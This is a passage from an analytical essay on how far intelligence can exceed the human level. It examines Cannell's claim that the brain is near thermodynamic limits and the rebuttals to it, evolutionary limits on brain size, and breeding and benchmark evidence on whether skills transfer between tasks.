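Their worked example compares two language models trained on the same text, one with 410 million parameters and one with a billion. The larger model predicts a test text better, saving 0.45 bits per token (a word or part of a word), or 450 million bits over a billion tokens. Training it took about 4.4 billion joules more, so the gain is 0.1 bits per joule. But the number of tokens is arbitrary, and over a trillion tokens the same two models would score 100 bits per joule.

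Takahashi and Hayashi therefore recommend using such ratios to compare systems under the same stated rules, and treat Landauer's limit as a distant reference point. The rules include which energy to count. For a brain, this could be its own 20 watts, the roughly 100 watts used by the whole body, or the energy in all the food the person ate during twenty years of education.

Perrier (2025), in *Watts-Per-Intelligence*, derives a formula for the minimum power needed for a given amount of intelligence, but he assumes that intelligence can't exceed some constant times the number of irreversible operations. Nobody knows the constant, so we can't use the formula to calculate how far the brain is from the minimum.

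### Cannell's case for an efficient brain

Cannell argues, as he did about ATP, that the Landauer limit is the wrong standard for reliable operations. A useful switch needs an energy barrier high enough that heat rarely flips it. He puts the required energy at about 0.1 electronvolts for a 1% error rate, and about 1 electronvolt (1.6 × 10^-19 joules) for the reliability of a computer chip. The second figure is more than 50 times the Landauer limit.

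Cannell then estimates the energy a synaptic event needs. Synapses are analogue devices, in which the size of a current represents a number. The square-root rule for random counts, which also limits *E. coli*, applies to the charged particles in a current, so telling 256 levels (8 bits) apart takes around 65,000 particles (256 squared). He uses a figure of 100,000, each with a little under 0.1 electronvolts. At 10^14 to 10^15 operations a second, the brain's synapses would together need at least 0.1 to 1 watt.

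The estimate of the minimum energy depends heavily on the figure of 8 bits. Cannell cites measurements of about 5 bits for synapses in the hippocampus, a part of the brain involved in memory. Five bits need a sixty-fourth as many particles as eight, and so a sixty-fourth of the energy. He argues that synapses vary and that the most precise ones dominate the average energy use, which is reasonable but leaves the minimum quite uncertain.

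To estimate the energy the brain's wiring needs, Cannell models a wire as a row of tiles about a nanometre long, each of which uses up to 1 electronvolt to copy a bit from its neighbour. The brain's nerve fibres total about a billion metres. If they carry 10 bits a second, signalling needs at least about 1 watt, or 0.1 watts with less reliable signals. Adding the synapses brings the minimum to between 0.2 and 2 watts. Cannell assumes the brain uses 10 watts, which by his own figures is 5 to 50 times the minimum. He concludes that, for its size, the brain is within an order of magnitude or so of the limit.

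In *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (2021), William Levy and Victoria Calvert estimate that the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, uses 3.5 watts for communication and only 0.1 watts for computation. This partly supports Cannell, since wiring does seem to use the most energy, as he thought likely. But he expected the two to use similar amounts, and 0.1 watts is at the bottom of his range for the minimum power synapses could use. Either the cortex computes with almost perfect efficiency or his minimum is too high. The second seems more likely, though Levy and Calvert divide computation from communication differently than he does. They also find that a neuron's computation is about 10^8 times less efficient than the best possible.

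Cannell thinks the brain isn't smaller because it would overheat. He estimates that its parts would fit into a tenth of the radius, but the same 10 watts would then have to escape through a hundredth of the surface area. With no cooling except radiation, he says, even a normal brain would get hot enough to boil blood, and the smaller one would reach about 1,180 kelvin.

That last claim rests on a mistaken surface area. Cannell gives the brain 0.01 square metres, but a sphere of 1,000 cubic centimetres has almost five times as much. If that sphere lost 10 watts by radiation alone in empty space, it would settle at about 246 kelvin, well below freezing. More importantly, blood carries heat away from the brain and fans or liquids carry it away from chips, so one can infer little from radiation about how small either could be. Cooling does limit how tightly one can pack a computer, but the limit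 depends on the cooling system.

Neurons fire at most about a thousand times a second, while chips run at about a billion cycles a second. Cannell thinks the brain's slowness saves energy. If the energy per operation is already near its minimum, a brain with the same synapses would need 10 kilowatts to run a thousand times faster and 10 megawatts to run a million times faster. With a fixed 10 watts, a designer has to choose between a large, slow memory and a small, fast one, and a mind that learns for decades needs the large one.

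Because its parts are slow, the brain also has to think in few steps. People can recognise a complicated scene in 100 milliseconds to a second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred steps of about 10 milliseconds each. Cannell infers that no mind on ordinary hardware could think much faster than an artificial brain running at the same clock rate. This inference is the weakest part of his argument. Vision has long been under selection in enormous numbers of animals, and we may learn little from it about the best way to do algebra. Cannell accepts that the brain is probably inefficient at recent tasks such as multiplying large numbers.

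He concludes from this that *takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, should be slower if the brain is already close to the practical limit, because computers will have used up most of the possible improvement by the time they match it. If the brain were six orders of magnitude from the limit, computers that matched it would still have about six orders of magnitude left to gain. Ordinary progress might cover that in two decades, and AI that designed its own hardware might do so much faster.

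### Where the physics went wrong

In *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a user named DaemonicSigil disputed the physics. A reliable bit needs a high energy barrier, but not all the energy that holds the bit in place has to turn into heat. A suitable device could recover most of that energy when erasing the bit and lose only kT ln 2. Riedel told Open Philanthropy that people can build special-purpose devices that approach Landauer's limit.

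DaemonicSigil had similar objections to the other energy requirements. Cannell's analogue multiplication takes about 6,000 electronvolts, but a digital one could in principle take less than 0.32, almost 20,000 times less. Moving a bit has no minimum energy requirement. A hard drive drifting through space carries its data any distance without using energy, and whoever stops it can recover the energy that set it moving.

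Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which turn the full energy of each bit into heat. He considered the figure of 0.32 electronvolts nonsense because it leaves out the wiring that a real multiplier needs. When another commenter said that the phrase "thermodynamic limits" was misleading unless he specified conventional computers, Cannell agreed that he should be more careful to do so.

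His claim about wires fared worse, because it fails even for ordinary metal wires. Ege Erdil, another participant, suggested looking for a real cable that beats Cannell's minimum, and a user named spxtr found one. If 1 watt of signal enters 100 metres of a certain rigid coaxial cable, 0.094 watts come out and the rest becomes heat. A standard formula from information theory shows that the cable could carry up to 160 billion bits a second under these conditions. The loss is about 0.06 femtojoules (10^-15 joules) per bit per millimetre, compared with Cannell's lower bound of 10.

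The cable is more than two centimetres thick, too thick to fit in a chip or a skull. In *My side of an argument with Jacob Cannell about chip interconnect losses* (2023), Steven Byrnes looks at wires that do fit. He explains that a normal transistor needs about 500 millivolts to switch, while a signal needs only about 0.7 millivolts to travel down a wire reliably. Chips use the higher voltage for both because this is simpler. The energy lost in a wire grows with the square of the voltage, so the wires lose roughly half a million times more energy than necessary.

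Tiny voltage converters or a different kind of switch could remove most of this loss, and some laboratories have built prototypes. Byrnes considers such a change very hard but not impossible, and he doesn't expect it soon. He also calculated the loss expected from ordinary chip wires and got a number close to Cannell's supposed limit. Byrnes therefore thinks the match between that limit and real chips is a coincidence, though Cannell had taken it as support for his theory.

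Much of this took place in a contest that Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel announced in *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell’s Brain Efficiency* (2023). He admired Cannell's essay but felt unable to judge it, and he promised to reward serious technical engagement regardless of who was right. At the time, he found DaemonicSigil's post unconvincing because it seemed to rely on exotic computers that Cannell had excluded.

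After more than a hundred comments, Gietelink Oldenziel announced the winners in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* (2023). DaemonicSigil, Byrnes, Erdil and spxtr, all critics of Cannell, got $150 each, and Cannell himself paid part of the money. DaemonicSigil won for a second post, which calculated in detail the time and energy needed to erase a bit. Gietelink Oldenziel had become much more sceptical of Cannell and thought the tile model was probably invalid, though he still found many of the essay's points about design trade-offs sensible. The cable is strong evidence, and anyone can check the arithmetic. Gietelink Oldenziel's change of mind adds little to it, since he calls himself a layman.

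### Neurons against chips

Yudkowsky also objected in the contest thread, with an argument that doesn't depend on a theory of wires. To pass on one signal, a synapse releases about 10,000 molecules of neurotransmitter and later takes them back up, and thousands of ions flood through the membrane and have to be pumped out again. He couldn't see how such a process could be within three orders of magnitude of the best possible efficiency. Cannell replied that precise analogue arithmetic takes many particles, for the reason given above. This answers the objection if the brain needs that much precision in so many places, but nobody has shown that it does.

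We can at least compare the brain with existing chips. Nvidia rates its B200, an AI chip, at about 4.5 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second at 1,000 watts, or 4.5 × 10^12 per joule. Cannell estimates that a 20-watt brain handles 5 × 10^12 synaptic events per joule. If each event counts as one multiplication and one addition, the brain does 10^13 operations per joule, about twice as many as the chip. If each event counts as ten times as many operations, which is Cannell's upper estimate, the brain does about 22 times as many as the chip.

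In practice the chip is less efficient than its rating, because it has to wait for data and so rarely works at full speed. Takahashi and Hayashi assume only 2.5 × 10^11 operations per joule for the training of their two language models, which would make the brain at least 40 times as efficient. Moving data also takes a lot of energy. According to Cannell, a brain-sized network has about 10^15 bits of connection strengths, and moving all of them three centimetres from memory to processor would take about 3,000 joules, or 300 kilowatts if done a hundred times a second. The brain avoids this because each synapse both stores a connection strength and computes with it.

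These factors depend on treating a synaptic event as useful arithmetic. A commenter under the *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* pointed out that much of Cannell's analysis resembles a method from Joe Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy. That method estimates the computation needed to model the brain's mechanisms, which isn't the same as the computation the brain performs. A detailed simulation of a falling brick may need billions of operations even though the brick doesn't compute anything. If thinking needs much less arithmetic than a faithful model of a brain does, the brain could be close to the best neural hardware and still be an inefficient way to think.

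### Which restrictions count

In the contest thread, Cannell summed up his claim as the brain being near the Pareto front for practical 10-watt computers. Most of his critics' remaining objections are to the restrictions "practical" or "10-watt", and more physics can't resolve them.

Reversible computers, which avoid erasing bits, are the main way around the practical limit. Cannell thinks they would be big, slow and sensitive to noise, and he points out that almost nobody works on them. Wolpert told Open Philanthropy that physicists in his field see reversible computing as a non-starter. DaemonicSigil replied that the difficulty of the methods known today is not enough to show what future inventors can never build. Cannell's restriction is sensible for the next decade or two, but it assumes too much when the question is the highest intelligence that could ever exist.

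The 10-watt limit is harder to defend, because a machine's power isn't limited by what one body can eat. Byrnes pointed out that an AI with a human's abilities and a thousand times the brain's power consumption would still cost less in electricity than his local minimum wage. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which costs $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. Byrnes also imagined brains grown in vats, which could be far larger than a person could carry and cooled with something much colder than blood.

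Cannell largely agreed, but added that energy matters a great deal for robots and that the world's entire power output would run only about 250 million 20-kilowatt machines. He also said chip supply was a much tighter limit than electricity. This weakens his argument about takeoff, which assumes that growth depends mainly on computation per watt. A chip shortage might also slow takeoff, but it doesn't depend on how efficient the brain is.

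Cannell's essay predicts that if we knew how the brain learns, we could train a brain-sized model on about a thousand graphics chips in perhaps a month, at a cost of about a million dollars, and get a thousand copies of it. When a critic accused him of claiming that humans are near the upper limit of intelligence, Cannell denied believing this. He was arguing against Yudkowsky's scenario, in which an AI on ordinary hardware rewrites its own code and quickly becomes many orders of magnitude more efficient. That argument also requires the brain's software to be efficient, and he concedes that this part of his case is softer and less quantitative.

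### Why selection did not make people cleverer

If cleverer people were possible and cleverness is useful, selection should have favoured them. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008), in *The Wisdom of Nature*, call this kind of question the *evolutionary optimality challenge*. Anyone who proposes to improve a human trait has to explain why people haven't already evolved that way. Bostrom and Sandberg accept three sorts of explanation:

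- *Changed trade-offs*: the improvement used to cost more than it was worth, but conditions are different now.
- *Value discordance*: the improvement serves our goals but doesn't raise fitness.
- *Evolutionary restrictions*: the improvement needs tools, materials or steps that evolution didn't have.

The challenge is about human bodies, but the answers are also relevant to machines. For example, if the need for more food were all that kept people from being smarter, we could learn very little from human intelligence about what is possible.

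**Energy.** The brain makes up about 2% of the body's mass but uses about 20% of its energy, and 60% in newborns. Bostrom and Sandberg note that brains tend to be relatively small in lineages with high nutritional demands and low cognitive demands, such as bats that hunt in open surroundings. Energy use looks like a clear case of a changed trade-off. A brain that used 10% more energy would need another 2 watts, or about 41 kilocalories a day, which is less than half a banana. That could matter to a forager in a bad year, but it is negligible for most people today.

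The benefit of a larger brain may also be modest. Bostrom and Sandberg cite a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability. Brain volume typically varies between people by about 10%, so if size alone caused the whole correlation, a 10% larger brain would add about 5 IQ points, a third of a standard deviation. The food scarcity that kept the brain small would also have favoured any mutation that let it do the same work on less energy. The brain could therefore be efficient for its size and still be much less capable than a bigger one.

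**Birth.** A baby's head has to fit through its mother's pelvis, and walking upright limits how wide the pelvis can be. Caesarean sections have relaxed this limit, so this is another trade-off that has changed. But the pelvis restricts only the size of the head at birth, and the human brain grows mostly afterwards. Selection could have produced a larger adult brain by letting it grow for longer, so the birth canal can't fully explain why our brains aren't larger.

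**Childhood.** A child who matures later is more likely to die before having children. If 1% of children die each year, one more year of childhood reduces fitness by about 1%, even before counting the parents' extra work. That loss is 200 times the drift barrier for humans, so selection could easily have acted on it. Child mortality is now far lower in most countries, and people voluntarily spend two decades in education, so Bostrom and Sandberg suggest that a slightly longer period of brain growth might be a net benefit today even though it would have been a net loss in the past.

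A large enough gain in fitness from intelligence could have outweighed all three drawbacks. But the ability to prove theorems or learn quantum mechanics seldom helped our ancestors raise more children. The less extra intelligence would have raised their fitness, the less we can infer from the human level about how hard it is to exceed.

Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, doubts that general intelligence has much survival value. He accepts that it has made humans dominant, but notes that our species is only about 300,000 years old, while horseshoe crabs have lasted for over 450 million years, some 1,500 times as long. He argues that mass extinctions don't favour clever animals, and that general intelligence may be the only survival strategy that creates existential threats to the species that uses it.

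Comparing humans' 300,000 years with horseshoe crabs' 450 million is unfair because it sets one species against a whole group. No single species of horseshoe crab has lasted that long, and the primates, the group that includes humans, are far older than 300,000 years. A risk of future extinction also couldn't explain why selection didn't make people cleverer, since selection acts only on present fitness. Klotz may well be right that intelligence is dangerous, but it could still have a great deal of room to grow.

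**Mutation load.** Every person carries many slightly harmful mutations, because new ones appear while selection is still removing old ones. Suppose a gene suffers a harmful mutation in one of every 100,000 copies per generation, and each carrier has 1% fewer children. Faulty copies then become more common until selection removes them as fast as mutation adds them, at about one copy in 1,000. If 5,000 such genes affected the brain, the average person would have ten faulty copies. These numbers are illustrative, but the faults would persist even under steady selection, and those with effects below the drift barrier could spread to everyone.

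Harmful mutations are the most promising kind of evolutionary limit for anyone who wants to improve on the human brain. Most people already have the working version of each affected gene, so repairing the mutations would require no new design and need not involve any trade-off. Repair would probably raise average intelligence towards the level of the ablest people alive, and perhaps somewhat beyond, because even they carry such mutations. But the possibility of repair gives no reason to expect a mind vastly more capable than theirs.

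**Small neurons.** A brain could also fit in more neurons if they were thinner, but thin nerve fibres are noisy. A fibre carries a signal by opening protein channels that let ions through its membrane, and heat sometimes opens a channel at random. One random opening hardly affects a thick fibre, but it can shift the voltage in a very thin one enough to set off a false signal. Faisal, White and Laughlin (2005), in *Ion-Channel Noise Places Limits on the Miniaturization of the Brain's Wiring*, put the lower limit at a diameter of about 0.1 micrometres, and the thinnest fibres in brains are close to that.

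Making the whole brain bigger causes a different problem, because signals have further to travel. In a fibre without an insulating sheath, signal speed grows only with the square root of the diameter. A fibre that carries signals twice as fast has to be four times as thick and takes up sixteen times the space, which makes the brain bigger still. Insulation helps, but it takes up room too. Plentiful food, safe births and longer childhoods would do nothing about either problem, so a brain made of neurons probably does have a practical limit. No one knows how far above the human brain that limit lies, and a machine with metal wires is not subject to it.

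## Whether success at one task carries over to others

The fourth premise of the argument for a high ceiling is that gains on single tasks add up to general intelligence. Neither a robot's sprint record nor a rat that is superb in mazes but poor at everything else is much evidence for this. Much depends on how often gains on one task carry over to others. If breeding rats for mazes also made them better at telling smells apart, a few improvements could raise capability broadly.

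### Transfer is not the same as correlation

Psychologists usually look for general intelligence in the correlations between individuals' scores on different tests, which the g factor summarises. But even if good maze-runners also tend to be good with smells, breeding rats for one ability won't necessarily improve the other, as the two invented colonies below show. Scores run from 0 to 10, and the last column gives the average after a breeder has selected the best maze-runners for many generations.

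| Colony and test | Rat 1 | Rat 2 | Rat 3 | Rat 4 | Average | Average after breeding for mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, maze | 4 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| A, smells | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| B, maze | 4 | 4 | 8 | 8 | 6 | 8 |
| B, smells | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 8 |

Suppose two colonies of rats are tested on mazes and on smell, then bred for their maze scores. In colony A, the two scores have a correlation of 0.8 because some rats caught worms as pups, and sick rats do badly at everything. Pups don't inherit the infection, so the breeding spreads genes that help only in mazes, and the smell scores don't change. In colony B, the scores are uncorrelated at first because the rats all learn equally fast and differ only in traits that affect one test or the other. During the breeding, a mutation appears that speeds up every kind of learning. It spreads because it helps in the maze, and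 the smell scores rise too.

Animal breeders have a formula for the more usual case, in which the inherited differences exist from the start. It uses the *genetic correlation*, r, which measures how far the same inherited differences affect both traits. If selection raises maze scores by R standard deviations, smell scores should change by about

R × r × (h of smells / h of mazes),

where h is the square root of a trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from inherited differences. If both tests are equally heritable and r is 0.2, a gain of three standard deviations in the maze brings 0.6 on smells. The ordinary correlation between scores doesn't appear in the formula. It mixes inherited causes with everything else, including worms.

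### Tryon's maze-bright and maze-dull rats

The best-known attempt to breed cleverer animals began in 1927, when the psychologist Robert Tryon tested 142 unselected rats in a maze with 17 blind alleys. *The Genetics of Behavior* (Hall, 1951) describes how each rat ran the maze 19 times and was scored on how often it entered a blind alley. Tryon then mated the best rats from the best litters with each other, and the worst from the worst litters, for 18 generations. After about seven generations, the scores of the "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" lines hardly overlapped, and further selection added little to the difference.

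Tryon's method limited how much his expectations could have affected the difference between his lines, a concern some readers have raised. A machine put the rats into the maze, and an electric recorder counted their errors. In 1963 Rosenthal and Fode told students that ordinary rats were maze-bright or maze-dull, and the supposedly bright ones did slightly better. *Tryon's Rat Experiment*, an online overview, points out that nobody handled Tryon's rats during the test, and that the difference in the students' experiment was far smaller than the gap between Tryon's lines.

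Other tests showed what breeding had changed. In 1949 L. V. Searle compared ten rats from each line on thirty measures from several mazes and tests of emotional reactions. The maze-bright rats kept their advantage in Tryon's maze, but the maze-dull rats did as well or better on some other measures. Searle found no evidence that the lines differed in their capacity to learn. The bright rats cared more about food, which was the reward in Tryon's maze, and less about getting out of water. The dull rats were more afraid of the apparatus, including its moving doors.

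The lines also approached problems differently. Krechevsky (1933) put them in a box where the correct path changed at random, so no rule could work. According to Hall, the bright rats mostly tried rules about place, such as always turning left, and the dull rats tried rules about what they saw. Unselected rats tried both about equally. A preference for place would help greatly in a maze with a fixed layout but would hinder a rat when the answer depended on something visible.

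Markowitz and Sorrells (1969), in *Performance of "maze-bright" and "maze-dull" rats on an automated visual discrimination task*, found such a handicap. They trained 25 descendants of Tryon's lines to escape an electric shock by running to a lit compartment. After a rat had chosen correctly ten times in a row, they reversed the rule so that the dark compartment was safe. They reversed it three times in all. The light switched between left and right at random, so the rats could not rely on position.

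| Average per rule | Maze-bright line | Maze-dull line |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed | 119.3 | 92.7 |
| Errors | 51.0 | 37.0 |

The "dull" rats needed 22% fewer trials. When the safe side was simply left or right, the lines did equally well. A larger series of experiments, with 100 descendants, gave the same result for visual tasks whether the rats worked for rewards or to avoid punishment, so the shocks can't be the whole explanation. An earlier study, however, had found the bright line better at telling horizontal from vertical stripes. Markowitz and Sorrells also cite evidence that the bright line's advantage in mazes disappeared when the trials were spread over a long period. They recommend dropping the labels "maze-bright" and "maze-dull".

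An inherited advantage can depend on upbringing, even in a single kind of maze. Cooper and Zubek (1958) studied a different pair of selected lines, which had been raised in ordinary laboratory cages throughout the breeding programme. They reared some pups in cages with ramps, tunnels and other objects, and others in bare cages.

| Rearing | Errors, bright line | Errors, dull line |
|---|---|---|
| Bare cages | 170 | 170 |
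| Ordinary cages | 117 | 164 |
| Cages with many objects | 111 | 120 |

The breeders had selected for good performance after one particular upbringing, and most of the advantage didn't carry over to the others.

Selection on one trait can still change others. Hall bred rats for fearfulness. To measure it, he put each rat in a brightly lit enclosure for two minutes a day for twelve days and counted the days on which it defecated or urinated. Unselected rats averaged about 4 such days. After nine generations, the fearful line averaged about 10 and the calm line less than 2. In fights between pairs of rats, 15 calm rats started 326 attacks and 15 fearful rats started 68, although Hall had not bred either line for aggression. The effect spread through temperament, so a line bred for calm might score better on many learning tests because it is calmer, without learning any faster.

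### Flies that learn what to avoid

A rat could succeed in Tryon's maze without being a better learner. Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki avoided much of this problem in a fruit fly experiment published in 2002. They let flies lay eggs on two jellies, one orange and one pineapple, and put bitter quinine in one of them. A few hours later they offered both jellies again without the quinine, and bred the next generation from eggs laid on the jelly that had not been bitter. They kept changing which fruit was bitter, so an inborn taste for either one was no use in the long run, and a fly had to learn and remember which jelly to avoid.

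From about the 15th of 51 generations, the selected flies were clearly better than unselected ones at avoiding the jelly that had been bitter. They both learned faster and remembered better. The improvement also appeared with new flavours. In a later experiment, Mery, Kawecki and colleagues shook flies while exposing them to an odour, then let them choose between that odour and another. Seven selected lines avoided the odour paired with shaking better than five unselected lines.

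This is real transfer, since the punishment, the apparatus and the response had all changed. But the two tasks are still similar, because in both a fly has to connect a smell or taste with something unpleasant, and it may well use mostly the same nerve cells to do so. The experiments don't show whether these flies would also be better at finding their way or recognising a shape.

Larvae from the populations selected for better learning competed less well for scarce food, even though they weren't using what the adults had to learn. Kawecki's group later found that the selected flies had lifespans about 15% shorter than unselected ones, and that flies bred for long life were almost 40% worse at learning. Wild flies may therefore learn less well than they could because better learning would harm them too much in other ways.

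### Guppies with larger brains

Alexander Kotrschal and colleagues bred guppies for relative brain size rather than for success at a task. Since they had to kill a fish to weigh its brain, they let each pair breed first, then kept the offspring of the parents with the largest or smallest brains. They ran the experiment three times, starting with 75 pairs each time. According to *Expression change in Angiopoietin-1 underlies change in relative brain size in fish*, the two groups differed in relative brain size by 9% after two generations. *Brain size does not predict learning strategies in a serial reversal learning* reports that by the fifth generation the difference was 15.4% and the large-brained fish had 11.9% more neurons.

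The first learning test, published in 2013, required females to tell a set of two symbols from a set of four to get food, and the large-brained fish did better. Susan Healy and Candy Rowe doubted that this showed better learning, but Kotrschal, Rogell and colleagues defended their interpretation in *The benefit of evolving a larger brain* (2013). A test with a different reward strengthens their case. In *A larger brain confers a benefit in a spatial mate search learning task* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2014), males had to find their way through a maze to a female, and those with larger brains learned the route faster.

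Other tests gave more mixed results:

| Test | Large-brained fish compared with small-brained ones |
|---|---|
| Telling two symbols from four (females) | Better |
| Learning a route to a mate (males) | Faster |
| Learning which colour earns food (females) | No difference |
| Learning the opposite rule afterwards (females) | Better |
| Finding an efficient strategy over ten reversals (females) | No difference |
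| Surviving in a stream with a predator (females) | Better |
| Surviving in a stream with a predator (males) | No difference |

An efficient strategy for repeated reversals is to switch to the other colour as soon as the usual one stops being rewarded. The large-brained females in that experiment learned and remembered better on average, but were no more likely to use this strategy. To test survival with a predator, Kotrschal and colleagues released 4,800 tagged fish into artificial streams. *Brain size affects female but not male survival under predation threat* reports that large-brained females survived about 13.5% better, but large-brained males did not survive better. Males are brightly coloured, so a predator may find them too easily for a slightly better brain to help.

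A larger brain improved several different skills, a broader transfer than anyone found in Tryon's rats. Enlarging the whole brain adds neurons to many circuits at once, whereas selecting rats for performance in one maze can succeed by changing their appetite. But the benefits were patchy, and nobody has shown that they would continue if the brain grew by 100% instead of 15%.

In the original experiment, breeding for larger brains shrank the guts of males by about 20% and those of females by about 8%, and reduced the number of young in the first brood by about 19%. *The effect of brain size evolution on feeding propensity, digestive efficiency, and juvenile growth* (Kotrschal, Corral-Lopez and colleagues, 2015) reports that the large-brained fish did not make up for their smaller guts by eating more or digesting better, and that large-brained females grew more slowly when young. The large-brained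 fish were also no keener to eat than the others, so hunger probably does not explain their performance in the learning tests, where food was the reward.

### Is there a g factor in animals?

No breeding experiment has selected animals for average performance on many tests, so most of the evidence about general intelligence in animals comes from correlations between individuals. Anderson (1993) measured the speed and accuracy of reasoning, flexibility and interest in novelty in 22 rats, and found that one factor could account for the correlations among these measures. In a second group, rats with heavier brains tended to score higher on the factor. With only 22 animals, however, two unrelated measures typically show a correlation of about 0.2 in either direction by chance.

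Louis Matzel and colleagues (2003) tested 56 mice on five tasks, which ranged from finding a platform in water to recognising the smell that marked food. All the scores correlated positively, and one factor accounted for 38% of the variation. Results for chimpanzees are less consistent. In 2010, Herrmann and colleagues found no general factor in 106 chimpanzees or in 105 children who took the same tests. In 2014, Hopkins and colleagues found one in 99 chimpanzees and estimated that about half the variation in it was heritable.

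Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik reviewed this literature in *The evolution of general intelligence* (2017). They concluded that recent studies of rodents and primates were consistent with general intelligence, but that researchers still had to confirm that the statistical factor measured it, especially in primates. The journal printed many replies. *"Birdbrains" should not be ignored in studying the evolution of g* (2017) objected that the review relied too heavily on mammals. Birds could add evidence like that from a 2018 study of 56 wild Australian magpies, in which one factor accounted for about 65% of the variation in four tasks and females with higher scores raised more young. In *General intelligence is a source of individual differences between species* (2017), Woodley of Menie, Fernandes and colleagues focused more on the separate question of how a factor within a species relates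 to differences between species.

Arden and Zietsch (2017) put the most basic objection in the title of their reply, *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed why in 1916. Suppose the brain contains a thousand independent processes and each test depends on a random 200 of them. Any two tests then share about 40 processes, and their scores correlate at about 40/200, or 0.2. With enough tests, a g factor appears even though no process in this brain is general.

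Thomson's model doesn't rule out transfer. Selection on one test would improve some of the 200 processes it uses, and any other test would also use a fifth of those. So breeding animals to solve mazes would produce a modest gain on almost every other test. The amount of transfer matters more for the upper bound on general intelligence than whether a single mechanism causes the transfer.

In *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier and colleagues (2020) collected 555 correlations between animals' scores on pairs of cognitive tests. The average was 0.185, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.087 to 0.287. At that average, scores on one test account for only about 3% of the variation in scores on another. The researchers called this relatively weak support for general intelligence.

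This weak correlation is compatible with the more impressive percentages in individual studies. If k tests all have the same correlation r with each other, the largest component in a standard analysis accounts for

(1 + (k − 1) × r) / k

of the total variation. With five tests and no correlation at all, the share is already 20%. A correlation of 0.185 raises it to 35%, close to the 38% that Matzel's group found in mice. A percentage of this kind means little unless one also knows the number of tests.

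Unreliable tests could make the relationship look weaker than it is. If animals' scores on a test vary a lot by chance from day to day, they correlate less with scores on other tests. When two tests each have a reliability of 0.5, a true correlation of 0.37 appears as about 0.185. Few studies test the same animals often enough to correct for this.

### Hunger, boldness and health

Anything that affects scores on every test can produce a g factor, even if it has nothing to do with thinking. Suppose hunger accounts for 20% of the variation in each of five food-rewarded tests, and the rest of each score depends on unrelated skills. Every pair of tests then has a correlation of 0.2, slightly above Poirier's average, and the largest component accounts for 36% of the variation. Tryon's food-motivated rats might well have looked generally intelligent on these tests.

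Boldness has a similar effect. A shy animal that sits in a corner gets low scores on both a puzzle box and a maze, regardless of what it could have learned. Matzel's group tried to prevent this by using tasks that involved different rewards, senses and movements. Weight and general activity made little difference to how the mice did, but mice that explored more also tended to learn better. This correlation could mean that exploring gave those mice more chances to learn, or that better learners were more inclined to explore.

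Poor health can also lower every score. Hall quotes the geneticist W. L. Russell's warning that mothers can pass parasites to their young until a whole inbred line is infected, which makes the infection look like an inherited difference. Harmful mutations make it even harder to separate poor health from inherited differences, because a mouse with many of them may have a slightly worse heart, worse eyes and a worse brain. Breeding out these mutations would count as transfer, but the gain would be limited, as it would be from repairing human mutations.

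In the discussion under the LessWrong post *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, one commenter argued that people obviously have a "sports quotient", because someone who weighs 500 pounds or has a bad leg will do badly at tennis, sprinting and football alike. Another answered that Olympic athletes have very different builds depending on their sport. These observations can both be true, because health and weight affect nearly every sport across the whole population, but among the best athletes an improvement for one sport, such as a shot-putter's bulk, is often a drawback in another. A g factor in ordinary animals may likewise come mostly from defects that impair many abilities at once, and be little guide to how capable an exceptional mind could be.

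Researchers can reduce these problems by varying the rewards, letting the animals get used to the equipment, and measuring hunger, boldness and health separately. An even better approach would be to improve one ability and see what else changes. Light and colleagues (2010) trained mice to keep track of two mazes at once, which puts a heavy load on working memory, the short-term storage of information in use. The trained mice then did better on five learning tasks. Training that demanded less attention produced a smaller benefit. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than any correlation, but it came from a single laboratory.

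### Evolved bodies and trained models

Simulations allow a cleaner test, because an experimenter can repeat evolution in different surroundings while keeping everything else the same. In *Embodied intelligence via learning and evolution* (2021), Gupta and colleagues evolved virtual animals made of jointed limbs. Each new body learned to control itself by trial and error, and the best performers left altered copies of themselves. One set evolved on flat ground and only had to move forward, another had to cross hills, steps and rubble, and a third had to push a box to a target over similar ground. Each run tested about 4,000 bodies.

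Gupta and colleagues then gave the best bodies from each environment eight new tasks, such as patrolling between two points, climbing a slope, escaping from a hilly area and controlling a ball. Overall, bodies from the most demanding environment learned these tasks better than bodies from flat ground. Evolution had also favoured bodies that learned faster, even though selection depended only on final performance.

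The controllers learned every task from scratch, so no skill carried over. The body's shape did carry over, and it made some movements easier to learn. The new tasks were also fairly similar to the old ones, since all of them involved moving around or moving an object. The experiment still shows that the same evolutionary process can produce specialists or more versatile bodies, depending on what it selects for. The bodies evolved on flat ground were specialists, like a robot built to set a sprint record.

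For AI models, the usual evidence is again correlation. In 2025 the research institute Epoch AI analysed models' scores on many benchmarks and found one large factor, which it interpreted as general capability. A smaller factor separated models that were good at long tasks but weaker at vision and mathematics, a pattern so typical of Anthropic's Claude models that Epoch called it "Claudiness". The large factor is hard to interpret because the models differ greatly in size and training. Among children, shoe size and vocabulary correlate because both increase with age. Similarly, models trained with more computing power do better at almost everything. Developers also train their models on overlapping collections of text, and often on exercises that resemble several benchmarks, so scores can rise together without any transfer between tasks. Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to remove part of this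 effect in scores from more than 1,500 models, many of which were modified versions of the same few base models. After allowing for the base model, they found three linked factors, which they interpreted as general problem-solving, following instructions and mathematical reasoning. A more direct test would be to train two copies of a model identically except for one skill, then compare them on tasks that don't use it.

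### When to expect transfer

The main difference between the fly and rat experiments is whether the animals could succeed through traits that suited only one task. Tryon's maze stayed the same for 18 generations, so a rat could do well by being hungry and thinking in terms of places. Mery and Kawecki kept changing which fruit was bitter, so the flies could do well only by learning. Varied demands favour transfer because they remove the advantage of such single-task traits. The rough ground and box-pushing in Gupta's experiments probably had the same effect.

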